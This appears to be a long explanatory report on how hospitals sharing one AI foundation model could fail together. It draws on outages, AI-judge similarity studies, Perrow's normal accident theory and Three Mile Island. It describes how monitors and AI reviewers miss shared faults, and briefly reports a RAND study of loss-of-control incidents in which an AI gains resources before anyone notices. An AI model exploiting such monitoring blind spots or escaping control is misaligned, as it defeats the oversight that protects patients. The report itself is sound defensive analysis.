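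Staff shortages are mainly a danger when hospitals fail together, because a hospital that fails alone can borrow staff from others. Lost skill can hurt patients even at a single hospital, although a practised colleague from elsewhere could help. But if all twenty hospitals adopted their assistants in the same year, there may be no practised colleagues nearby. Lost skill is then a fault the hospitals share, even if their assistants run on different models.

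Frequent small failures could keep staff prepared for a large one. If a hospital's assistant is down for one morning a month, its pharmacists get regular practice working without it. If a more reliable assistant fails only once in five years, they may be badly out of practice when it does, along with every other customer's pharmacists.

### Running out of room to adapt

A team under pressure can seem to be coping until shortly before it fails. David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, calls it "saturation" when a team has no room left to adapt. Until then, the team has what he calls capacity for manoeuvre, such as a colleague who can come in early or a task that can wait. In the slides for a talk, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), he argues that people and machines should change what they are doing before they reach saturation.

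At the hospital with four practised pharmacists, they check by hand all 60 prescriptions that arrive each hour, so a manager who counts finished prescriptions sees a normal day. But the pharmacists have cancelled their breaks and stopped answering questions from the wards. If one goes home ill, the backlog grows by 15 prescriptions an hour. The manager should look for help when the pharmacists start skipping breaks, while there is still time for someone to arrive.

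The San Diego figures are consistent with this pattern. During the attack, the two departments scanned possible stroke patients in a median of 18 minutes, compared with 19 before it. Anyone watching only stroke care would have thought the departments were coping well. But the number of patients who left without seeing a clinician more than doubled. The departments may have kept their most urgent care fast by letting less urgent patients wait, which is sensible but can't continue indefinitely.

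Automation can keep the people who will have to take over from seeing that a system is running out of capacity. Woods's slides summarise Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. In some, one automatic system compensated for another's misbehaviour and put the aircraft in an unusual state that was harder for the crew to recover from. Crews who had trouble changing the automation's settings could also end up taking control late and abruptly. A hospital could face a similar problem if a backup assistant does the main assistant's work all morning without alerting staff, then fails at noon, when the waiting list is longest.

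Teams often avoid running out of capacity by lending it to one another. In a joint failure, they all near their limits at the same time, and a team with a little spare capacity has good reason to keep it. Spare capacity is harder to measure than the number of beds or staff, so a region may not know how little it has.

### Emergency plans for AI

For hospitals to ask for help before they run out of capacity, somebody has to decide when a set of failures has become an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, covers the more extreme case of loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own, with possibly catastrophic results.

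They found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing or responding to such incidents. Nobody had agreed on the best warning signs or set a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment might also fail if a system had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers set rules for raising the alarm and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making companies report incidents.

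The missing threshold also matters when an AI is not out of control in this sense, as when a prescription assistant has a gap in its knowledge. Emergency services can send spare pharmacists without understanding how the AI works. But if each of twenty hospitals waits until it is sure its own problem is serious, all twenty may call for help on the same afternoon, with their reserves already gone.

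Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, CNAS (2025), a security think tank, judged the government's AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but found gaps in its coverage and open questions about who has authority. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three classes of severity so that the response can be proportionate to the incident.

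Plans also need practice. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a simulated ransomware attack at a German university hospital. The organisers knew of no earlier exercise of this kind at a large German hospital. A hospital that has never rehearsed losing its ordinary computers has probably not rehearsed losing its AI assistant while neighbouring hospitals lose theirs.

### When improvisation works

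Sociologists who study disasters have long argued that panic is rare, and that survivors and neighbours do much of the early rescue work without waiting for instructions. This is a good reply to much of the argument above, because people who can do that after an earthquake should be able to manage without software, especially as the roads, phones and buildings may be intact.

Evidence from hospitals gives some support for this. In San Diego, clinicians told Dameff and colleagues that the first two weeks were the worst, before hospitals had found workarounds. The white paper on cancer treatment describes a centre that lost its treatment-planning software, patient records and phones to ransomware on a Monday and was treating 40 patients again by Friday. In Canada, hospitals kept death rates for several common illnesses fairly steady through the worst surges of the pandemic.

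Improvisation works best for tasks that many people can do and that can wait a little. Porters can carry paper prescriptions to the pharmacy, retired nurses can answer phones, and a surgeon can postpone a knee operation. In the pharmacy example, this kind of help might free enough of the pharmacists' time to prevent the backlog.

It works much less well when a task needs a rare skill, special equipment or information that exists only in the failed system. A volunteer can't judge whether two drugs are safe together, and nobody can safely guess a patient's radiation dose. The cancer centre recovered quickly, but even four days would be too long for a patient who needs a drug within the hour.

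After an earthquake, much of the help comes from places the earthquake did not reach. If a shared foundation model fails across a country, there may be no unaffected hospital within driving distance to send a pharmacist. People also improvise only when they know something is wrong, and a flawed assistant may give no sign of it.

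## How can a shared failure hide from the people watching for it?

Hospitals notice an outage without help, but they need monitoring to find wrong answers that look normal.

A shared failure can defeat monitoring in four ways:

- The monitor runs on the system that has failed, so it stops too.
- The monitor has the same blind spots as the system it checks.
- The monitor looks for sites that differ from their peers, and all the sites have changed together.
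- The monitor raises more alarms than anyone can read.

If one hospital's monitor stops working or has a blind spot, a neighbouring hospital with a different monitor may still raise the alarm. Comparisons between hospitals fail to reveal a problem only when many hospitals change together, which is also when alarms are most likely to pile up.

### A monitor that stops along with the system

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the trouble began in northern Ohio, where the control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy had lost its alarms nearly two hours before the blackout.

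| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 2:41 | The main alarm server fails and a backup takes over |
| 2:54 | The backup fails |
| 3:05 | A major power line touches a tree and shuts off |
| 3:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 3:32 | A second major line touches a tree and shuts off |
| 3:41 | A third does the same |
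| 3:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the computers are not updating |
| 4:06 | A fourth major line shuts off, and the blackout spreads beyond Ohio |

The alarm software had stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the backup took over all its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later.

The computers automatically paged the IT staff when each server failed, but the operators got no warning that their alarms had stopped working. After the restart, the IT staff saw the server's programs running and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. Investigators found no sign that any operator noticed the flat lines.

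FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. A neighbouring company, American Electric Power, called at 2:32 p.m. about a line that had briefly shut off, and again at 3:19 to confirm it. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later, American Electric Power, misled by FirstEnergy's failed monitor, dismissed a correct reading from its own working equipment as a "fluke".

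No operator reported the problem to the IT staff until 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. The operators' log has an entry for 2:14 p.m. that mentions the loss of alarms, but investigators couldn't establish when someone wrote it.

A regional coordinator called MISO was supposed to provide a second check, but its monitoring also failed that afternoon, for unrelated reasons. Its software for predicting overloads went wrong at about 12:15 p.m. because it had outdated information about a different line. An analyst corrected this, forgot to switch the automatic checks back on, and went to lunch. Further problems kept the software from working properly until 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

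The Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 p.m. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout affected.

Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout, though. The operators, who had no simulator training for emergencies, realised that something was wrong about 20 minutes before the wider blackout began, but didn't cut demand in that time. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the reliability organisation NERC, also attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. Still, with working alarms the operators would have had an hour after the first major line failed, instead of 20 minutes.

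A hospital could also mistake a fault for an improvement in safety. If it counts only the dangerous prescriptions its assistant catches, a fault that makes the assistant miss them will lower the count even though patients are in more danger.

### Losing the tools for repair

When a loud failure disables the monitoring, people still know something is wrong, but they may struggle to find the cause. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down from late morning until evening, Eastern time. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centres. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check that capacity disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool to stop dangerous commands, but BTW Media, citing the company's account, reports that a bug in the tool let this one through.

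The engineers then couldn't connect to the servers they needed to repair. The outage had also disabled the system that translates internet names into addresses, and many of their tools for investigating network problems depended on it. According to Engadget, which relayed Facebook's explanation, the company had to send staff to its data centres, where security made it hard to get in and to change the equipment. According to Communications of the ACM, many news reports said employees couldn't log on to the company's internal communication tools either.

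In October 2025 a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, disrupted services including AWS Support, where customers go for help, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS restores services after overnight DNS failure in US-EAST-1 region* (2025). A company that depends on AWS might therefore lose its own service and have trouble asking for help at the same time.

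It was also hard to tell when the trouble was over. The Nation Thailand's article says the incident ended at 2:24 a.m. Pacific time on 20 October. But AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the end at 2:20 p.m., because some customers had connection errors from 5:30 a.m. until the early afternoon. A hospital that sent its extra pharmacists home at 2:24 a.m. might have needed them again about three hours later.

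The two outages are evidence that even large technology companies can let their repair or support tools depend on the systems those tools are meant to repair or support. Neither outage was hidden, and neither was an AI model failure, but the repair teams in the hospital example had the same weakness when they relied on the model they were meant to repair.

### A monitor with the same blind spots

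People can't read everything that AI systems produce, so developers increasingly use one model to check another. The checker may run on separate computers and keep working during an outage, but still miss an error because it would make the same mistake itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether models give better marks to models that resemble them. They needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, since two good models will agree often just because both are usually right. They started from an existing measure:

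(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and fail independently, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they do so on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every possible answer, not just its first choice.

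Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges marked each written answer right or wrong without an answer key. The team used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from the larger Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

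Part of the correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. More capable judges may therefore be less biased in this way, but every judge in the study still showed the bias.

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will probably accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. It can make this mistake without recognising that the answer came from a similar model.

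Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on smaller models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved more when the two models in a pair started out less similar (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy). A supervisor that makes different mistakes is more useful, even if it is weaker overall.

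Such supervisors may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Other researchers have found the same pattern in models that a hospital might use as backups. The models were only slightly more similar on harder questions in Goel and colleagues' study, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

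These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues couldn't make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its ability. They measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, whereas a hospital's reviewer might read long explanations. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not apply to current ones. The result is still good evidence that using another company's model as the reviewer does not by itself make the review independent.

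### When AI writes, defends and tests the same software

Software companies can lose several independent checks at once in this way. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) considers a company where AI models write the code, defend it against attacks and test it for weaknesses. If one family of models does all three jobs, the same blind spots may affect all three.

Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio. Researchers plant flaws in some programs and count how many the reviewing model misses. They then count how many it misses among flaws that the writing model made itself. The ratio is

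miss rate on the writing model's own flaws / miss rate on planted flaws

If the reviewer misses 10% of planted flaws and 40% of the writing model's own, the ratio of the second rate to the first is four. A ratio of one would mean that the two models' failures are independent. If the writing model puts a serious flaw in 5% of its programs, a company that tested the reviewer only on planted flaws would expect 0.5% of programs to pass review with a serious flaw, but the true figure would be 2%.

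The ratio could also be above one because the writing model's own flaws are subtler than the planted ones, so that any reviewer would miss more of them. The company would still learn how much its reviewer misses in practice, but it would need to test a very different reviewer on the same flaws to find out whether the models' similarity was the cause.

Nobody has measured the ratio across all three jobs. Ghanem's paper contains no new experiment, and its idea that all three fail together is a hypothesis. The most relevant evidence covers only parts of that hypothesis, such as models that judge other models and programs that models write separately.

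The paper's criticism of existing standards does not depend on that hypothesis. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions while renting the same model, so separate staff and accounts would not ensure that they made different mistakes. A hospital and its outside auditor could have the same problem.

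Other kinds of checker can help. A conventional program that searches for a known type of coding error does not share a language model's assumptions, although it finds only the errors its developers wrote it to find. People also make different mistakes from models, but they can lose this advantage by reading the model's answer first. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. He recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's.

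AI reviewers may have a similar weakness. Reid and colleagues list "conformity bias" among the risks of using several AI agents together, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently. Three agents that read one another's conclusions may all approve a prescription, and a pharmacist could mistake their agreement for three separate opinions.

### When every site drifts together

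Some monitors look for sites with unusual results instead of judging individual answers. Suppose each of the twenty hospitals normally has about 10 medication errors a month. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the hospitals usually differ, is 2. A regional safety office investigates any hospital more than three standard deviations above the average, which normally means more than 16 errors.

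If one hospital's assistant develops a fault and its errors rise to 25, the regional average rises only to 10.75. This puts the hospital more than seven standard deviations above average, which triggers the alarm.

If the same fault raises errors to 25 at all twenty hospitals, the average also rises to 25, so no hospital differs from the average and the alarm doesn't go off. The same would happen if they all had 100 errors, because the office subtracts the average from each hospital's figure, which removes any change they have in common.

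The alarm can fail well before all twenty hospitals are affected. Many monitors recalculate the standard deviation from the latest figures, and a few very high figures make it larger. If k of n hospitals have the same high figure, none of them can be further above the average than

√((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)) standard deviations

| Hospitals with the same high figure, out of 20 | Greatest possible distance above the average (standard deviations) |
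|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0 |

If the alarm is set at three standard deviations, two hospitals that drift equally are enough to keep it from going off, however many errors they make. In practice their figures would differ a little, so one might still set it off. If five hospitals drifted together, any of them would be unlikely to set it off.

AI systems that look for attacks on computer networks can have a related weakness. As Ghanem explains, they learn a statistical picture of normal activity and flag departures from it. If their training data already contain an attack, they learn to treat it as normal.

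### Isn't a large failure easier to see?

People may notice a joint failure sooner because more of them can report it. This can be true even of silent failures, if the safety office compares each hospital with its own past instead of with other hospitals.

Suppose the fault adds only 1.5 errors a month at each hospital, and each hospital's monthly count has a standard deviation of 2, independently of the others. At a single hospital, a rise from 10 to 11.5 is less than one standard deviation and looks like ordinary variation. But the average of twenty hospitals has a standard deviation of 2/√20, or about 0.45, so the same rise in the average is more than three standard deviations. The office could therefore detect a shared fault too small for any single hospital to find.

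The objection is strong, but it relies on several conditions. Somebody has to collect the figures and look at the regional average. If each hospital sees only its own 11.5 errors, nobody has a reason to investigate. The hospitals' error counts must also vary independently. A bad flu season might raise errors everywhere, and the office would have to decide whether the rise came from the flu or from the AI. It could find out by comparing hospitals that use the assistant with hospitals that don't, unless every hospital in the region uses it.

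The fault must also appear after the office has started keeping records. If the assistants have missed the dangerous pair since the hospitals installed them, every month's figures since then include the poisonings, so comparing this month with last month won't reveal the problem.

Slow changes can also escape notice. If errors rise by half an error a month at every hospital, they double from 10 to 20 in twenty months. But a hospital that compares each month with the average of the previous three will see a difference of only one error, which is half a standard deviation. To notice the change, it has to keep comparing new results with the same older figures.

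All of these comparisons also assume that people recognise an error when it happens. If a patient who is already very ill dies after taking two drugs that interact, the doctors may blame the illness. Twenty such deaths at twenty hospitals are not much easier to recognise as errors than one, because each has an ordinary explanation.

### Too many alarms

Monitoring can also fail when every alarm works. Suppose a vendor's safety team can investigate 40 reports a day and normally receives 10, so it reads every report on the day it arrives. Then a faulty update reaches all twenty hospitals, and each sends 20 reports. Of the 400 reports, 396 are about a harmless formatting error and four are about a deadly dose.

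If the team takes the reports in random order, it has about a two-in-three chance of reaching none of those four on the first day. In an ordinary week, it would have looked at them within hours.

The 2003 blackout gives some evidence of how this can happen. MISO received signals that switches had opened on FirstEnergy's network, but its operators had to look up which power line each switch belonged to. They missed the signals, and MISO didn't discover until that evening that the first major line had failed at 3:05 p.m. Its analysis software was also not working properly, and at about 3 p.m. it listed several hundred possible problems.

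The Task Force does not establish that MISO's operators missed the important alarms because there were too many alarms. The effort needed to interpret each one may have mattered more. But the two problems make each other worse, because an operator who needs two minutes per alarm falls behind much sooner than one who needs ten seconds. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also faced more alarms than they could use during the 1979 accident.

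Asking people to approve every decision an AI system makes can create the same overload. Ghanem predicts that when there are many decisions, people will catch more errors by checking a sample carefully than by approving each one. Sampling would make sense only for reversible decisions, since most would go ahead unchecked. Its advantage is also still a prediction, based on older research in which people stopped checking machines that were usually right.

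The vendor could reduce the overload by using software to group similar reports, so that the team reads one report about the formatting error instead of 396. This works if the software can tell the deadly doses from the formatting errors. If it runs on the same foundation model as the assistants, it may not recognise the doses as dangerous and could put all 400 reports in one group.

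## What do tight coupling and normal accident theory add?

Every backstop takes time to work. A pharmacist has to read the chart, an engineer has to find the fault, and a safety team has to get through its reports. If harm comes faster than they can act, four backstops may help no more than one. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around two problems: operators lack time to respond, and they often can't tell what is going wrong.

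### Complexity and coupling

Perrow sorts systems along two dimensions. One is how their parts affect one another. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls a linear system, a broken machine holds up the machines after it and everyone can see why. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow notes that a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. A fault in one stage can then show up as a strange temperature in the other. Complex systems also tend to have instruments that measure things only indirectly, and "common-mode connections", in which one part serves several others.

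The other dimension is coupling. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes the book's definition, under which two parts are tightly coupled if there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them. In a tightly coupled process, steps can't wait, their order is fixed, and there is only one way to do the job, so designers have to provide every safeguard in advance. A loosely coupled process leaves people time to find an unplanned substitute.

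A system can have either property without the other:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dam, railway | Nuclear plant, chemical plant |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly line | University |

A university is complex, but if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can wait a week. According to the American health agency AHRQ's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, many healthcare organisations are complex in his sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

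Operators need time to work out what is happening in a complex system, and tight coupling means they don't have it. The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling lets a failure spread quickly, so somebody at the top has to give orders that everyone follows at once. But complexity makes failures puzzling, so the people closest to them need the freedom to investigate and respond. A regional safety office could order twenty hospitals to switch off their AI assistants within minutes, but only a pharmacist on the ward may know that the strange doses come from a damaged allergy list. Perrow doubts that an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at the same time, and concludes that systems with both properties will have accidents whatever their managers do. He calls these accidents normal because the system's design makes them inevitable, even if they are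 rare.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. One of its reactors was running at 97% power. Water in a sealed loop carried heat from the reactor to a second loop, where the heat turned water into steam for the turbine. Just after 4 a.m. the pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air system that controlled some of its valves. The turbine shut down, and within eight seconds the reactor did too. But a reactor keeps producing some heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling water.

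Emergency pumps started, but two closed valves blocked their water. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights showing that the valves were closed, and nobody noticed the other. An operator found and opened the valves after eight minutes.

Meanwhile, a relief valve had opened to let off pressure in the sealed loop. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light for this valve showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean the valve had closed.

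Two minutes into the accident, a safety system began pumping about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the sealed loop. That would have protected the reactor even with the valve stuck open. But the operators judged how much water the reactor had by the level in a tank connected to it, and that level was rising. They had been trained not to let the system fill up completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Steam then formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the tank, so the tank looked full even though the reactor was losing water.

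Other instruments did give clues. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but a slight valve leak usually kept it hot, so the operators thought little of it. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. One operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Nobody closed a backup valve until 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the leak began. By then much of the fuel had been without water for some time. Over half of the core eventually melted, though nearly all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant.

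Perrow counts four failures, apparently the loss of the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three had happened before, and he argues that the operators would have easily handled any of the four on its own. The closed valves cut off emergency water for eight minutes, but investigators later concluded that this made no significant difference to the outcome. The valves did their harm by distracting the operators from the leak.

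It is less clear how far anyone could have foreseen the combination. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The level in the tank rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water. The damage was slight because the reactor was at only 9% power and the leak ended after about 20 minutes. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power might damage the fuel. The President's Commission found that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants the correct response. It also pointed to a 1974 safety study whose estimates implied that an accident of this kind should be expected by 1979.

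Perrow replies that the operators followed their training, and that the designers had not imagined that steam could make the readings so misleading. He is right about what the operators knew that morning. But the operators did not foresee the interaction partly because people who had foreseen it did not tell them, and that failure is more ordinary and easier to correct than his theory suggests.

The accident is also a better example of complexity than of tight coupling. The operators had time to save the reactor, because the first signs of damaged fuel came about two hours after the pumps stopped and closing the backup valve was simple. But they used that time to work on the wrong problem.

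### Backstops in turn or all at once

Coupling matters more when a fault does its harm in minutes than when people have days to catch it. Suppose a hospital uses a foundation model to write a weekly report on which medicines to reorder. A pharmacist reads it on Monday, a manager approves the order on Wednesday, and the supplier packs it on Friday. One week the model confuses milligrams with micrograms, and the report lists a thousand times too much of a drug. If the pharmacist misses the mistake, the manager may notice the price, and if the manager doesn't, the supplier may call to check. Each has to act only if the previous one has failed. If each has an even chance of catching the mistake, independently of the others, it gets past all three only one time in eight.

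In the second job, the model sends doses directly to bedside pumps, which start within five seconds. The hospital employs the same people, but none of them can act before the drug starts to flow. Once a nurse raises the alarm, the hospital needs nurses to stop the pumps, pharmacists to find out who received what, doctors to treat the patients, and engineers to trace the fault, all at the same time. If the same model has made the same mistake at twenty hospitals, all twenty need this help in the same hour.

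Loose coupling can therefore protect hospitals even when they all fail together. In the earlier example with four repair teams, a hospital could manage without its assistant for two days before serious harm began. That reserve is a form of slack, and changing it changes the result:

| Days a hospital can manage without its assistant | Serious harm, one failure a week (site-days) | Serious harm, twenty failures at once (site-days) |
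|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

With five days of slack, the teams reach every hospital in time, even if all twenty fail on the same morning. With one day of slack, isolated failures do no serious harm, but twenty together cause 40 site-days of serious harm. If a wrong dose kills within the hour, the teams can't reach even one hospital in time, so failing together again makes no difference to what they can do. Tight coupling makes any failure more dangerous, but it makes joint failure especially dangerous when a backstop has just enough time to save one site.

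### Is a shared model's failure a normal accident?

Perrow distinguishes system accidents, in which several failures interact in an unforeseen way, from component failure accidents, in which a part breaks. Component failures are much more common, and he considers them preventable. His example of a component failure in a tightly coupled system is a dam that gives way, where people understand what happened but can't stop the water.

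If AI assistants at twenty hospitals all miss the same dangerous pair of drugs, it looks like a component failure. The hospitals were using the same model, and it lacked a piece of information. An engineer who tested the model on that pair would quickly find the fault.

The way the backstops fail looks more like a system accident. The repair teams depend on the same model, the safety office compares hospitals that all have the same fault, and the agency has promised the same three pharmacists to every hospital. Each arrangement is sensible on its own and may work for years. They interact only in a joint failure, and the hospitals may discover the connections when they are already short of staff.

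Some of this is foreseeable, though. Anyone who counts the hospitals and repair teams can predict that twenty simultaneous failures will form a queue. Such overload requires tight coupling, but Perrow's idea of complexity fits better when losing one protection hides the loss of another, as in 2003, when FirstEnergy's failed alarms led a neighbouring company to dismiss a correct reading.

The theory therefore supports the third step of the argument, in which backstops fail because the systems have failed together. It gives no reason to think that AI models share many faults or that something will trigger those faults simultaneously. It does suggest that standard equipment can add risk. If every hospital in a region buys the same assistant, the shared model is a common-mode connection between hospitals that previously had little to do with one another, even though the arrangement seems simpler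 to manage than twenty different products.

Perrow came to doubt that separate organisations are as tightly coupled as he had feared. Many people expected computers to fail together on 1 January 2000, because old software stored years as two digits. After a huge repair effort there were still many failures, but they stayed isolated. He concluded that his theory suits single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, and that the links between such systems may be loose enough for people to find ways around a failure. This is encouraging for hospitals, which can do a great deal without one another. But everyone knew the date of the millennium problem years ahead and was watching for trouble, and there would be no such warning of when a hidden fault in an AI model will cause failures.

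### Early applications to AI

Matthijs Maas brought the theory to AI in a 2018 paper on regulating for "normal AI accidents". *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) cites it in warning that pressure to release products before competitors can lead companies to neglect testing. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines the theory with others in a guide for people who use AI. It recommends looking at the properties of the whole system around an accident instead of searching for one root cause.

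Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI systems were already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products connected several models. They expected the coupling to tighten. They illustrate the growing complexity with machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each one. A modern neural network does the whole job at once, so an error in the middle is much harder to see. They also point out that a model with the same error rate as a person but a faster pace makes more mistakes before anyone can react. At an error rate of 1%, a pharmacist who handles 60 prescriptions an hour makes a mistake about every 100 minutes, while a model that issues a dose every five seconds makes one about every eight minutes.

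They add two properties to Perrow's list, availability and incompleteness. Almost anyone can obtain an AI model, unlike a reactor, so a failure can start in many places. Models are incomplete in that developers release them when they work only up to some level of accuracy and may do badly in unfamiliar conditions. Availability seems to matter more here, because twenty hospitals can end up using the same easily obtained model without anyone having decided that they should all depend on it.

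The essay was cautious even for its time. Bianchi and colleagues did not expect fatal risks from AI soon, and they relied on examples such as a voice assistant that let children order toys. Companies have since given AI agents much more freedom to act, which is the tighter coupling that the essay predicted. One of its remedies is a screen where a person must confirm each action, which loosens the coupling. That would give the bedside pumps a human check, but only if somebody has time to read the screen. A nurse who confirms hundreds of correct doses a day may soon press the button without looking.

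### Can anyone test the theory?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, has argued that Perrow's terms are too vague to measure and that the theory covers only a small share of real accidents. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies two further difficulties. A plant that has run safely for forty years doesn't count against the theory, because it may still have an accident. And whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

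The hospital example has this second problem. The accident is a component failure if the system is one hospital's assistant, but an interaction between many parts if the system is the whole region, with its agency, repair teams and safety office. Experts disagree about real cases too. Bianchi and colleagues write that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow classes it, along with the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, as the result of large and avoidable mistakes.

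The theory is at least partly testable. Perrow mentions a 1999 study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that found ways to measure complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and he reports that its results support his theory. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI products. A researcher could start by recording how long each product waits before its output takes effect and how many other systems use the same model, then check whether accidents are worse for products with short waits and widely shared models.

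### Organisations with few accidents

High reliability theorists are more hopeful. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They attribute the safety record to a shared commitment to safety, constant training, learning from near misses, and plenty of spare people and equipment. They also think an organisation can escape Perrow's dilemma about central control. An aircraft carrier, for example, has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

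Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that these organisations are safe largely because they are loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere, and the sailor can stop a landing but can't order one. If Dulac and colleagues are right, these cases support Perrow's view of what makes a system dangerous, but they don't show whether good management could make a tightly coupled system safe.

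A hospital could still borrow the idea by letting any pharmacist switch off the assistant without asking a manager. But if pharmacists at twenty hospitals do this on the same morning, all twenty hospitals will need extra staff at once, even if each decision was sensible locally. Someone in the region therefore has to know how many assistants are off. La Porte and a colleague also wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing. Nobody can claim that about a large foundation model, because even its developers can't fully explain its answers.

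### Safeguards that cause accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found that Perrow's explained them better. He later argued that redundancy can do more harm than good. Each safeguard is another part that can break or interact with others. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, added as a safety feature, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

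Redundancy can also make people careless. Dulac and colleagues note that the decision to launch Challenger in cold weather rested partly on the belief that a second rubber seal would hold if the first failed, but the cold had weakened both.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant fails on one prescription in 100, and the pharmacist who checks its work misses one in ten of those errors. If the two fail independently, one dangerous prescription in 1,000 reaches a patient. The hospital then buys a second assistant. With a beta factor of 0.1, both assistants fail together on about one prescription in 925. If the managers now feel safe enough to drop the pharmacist's check, patients are slightly worse off than they were with one assistant and the pharmacist.

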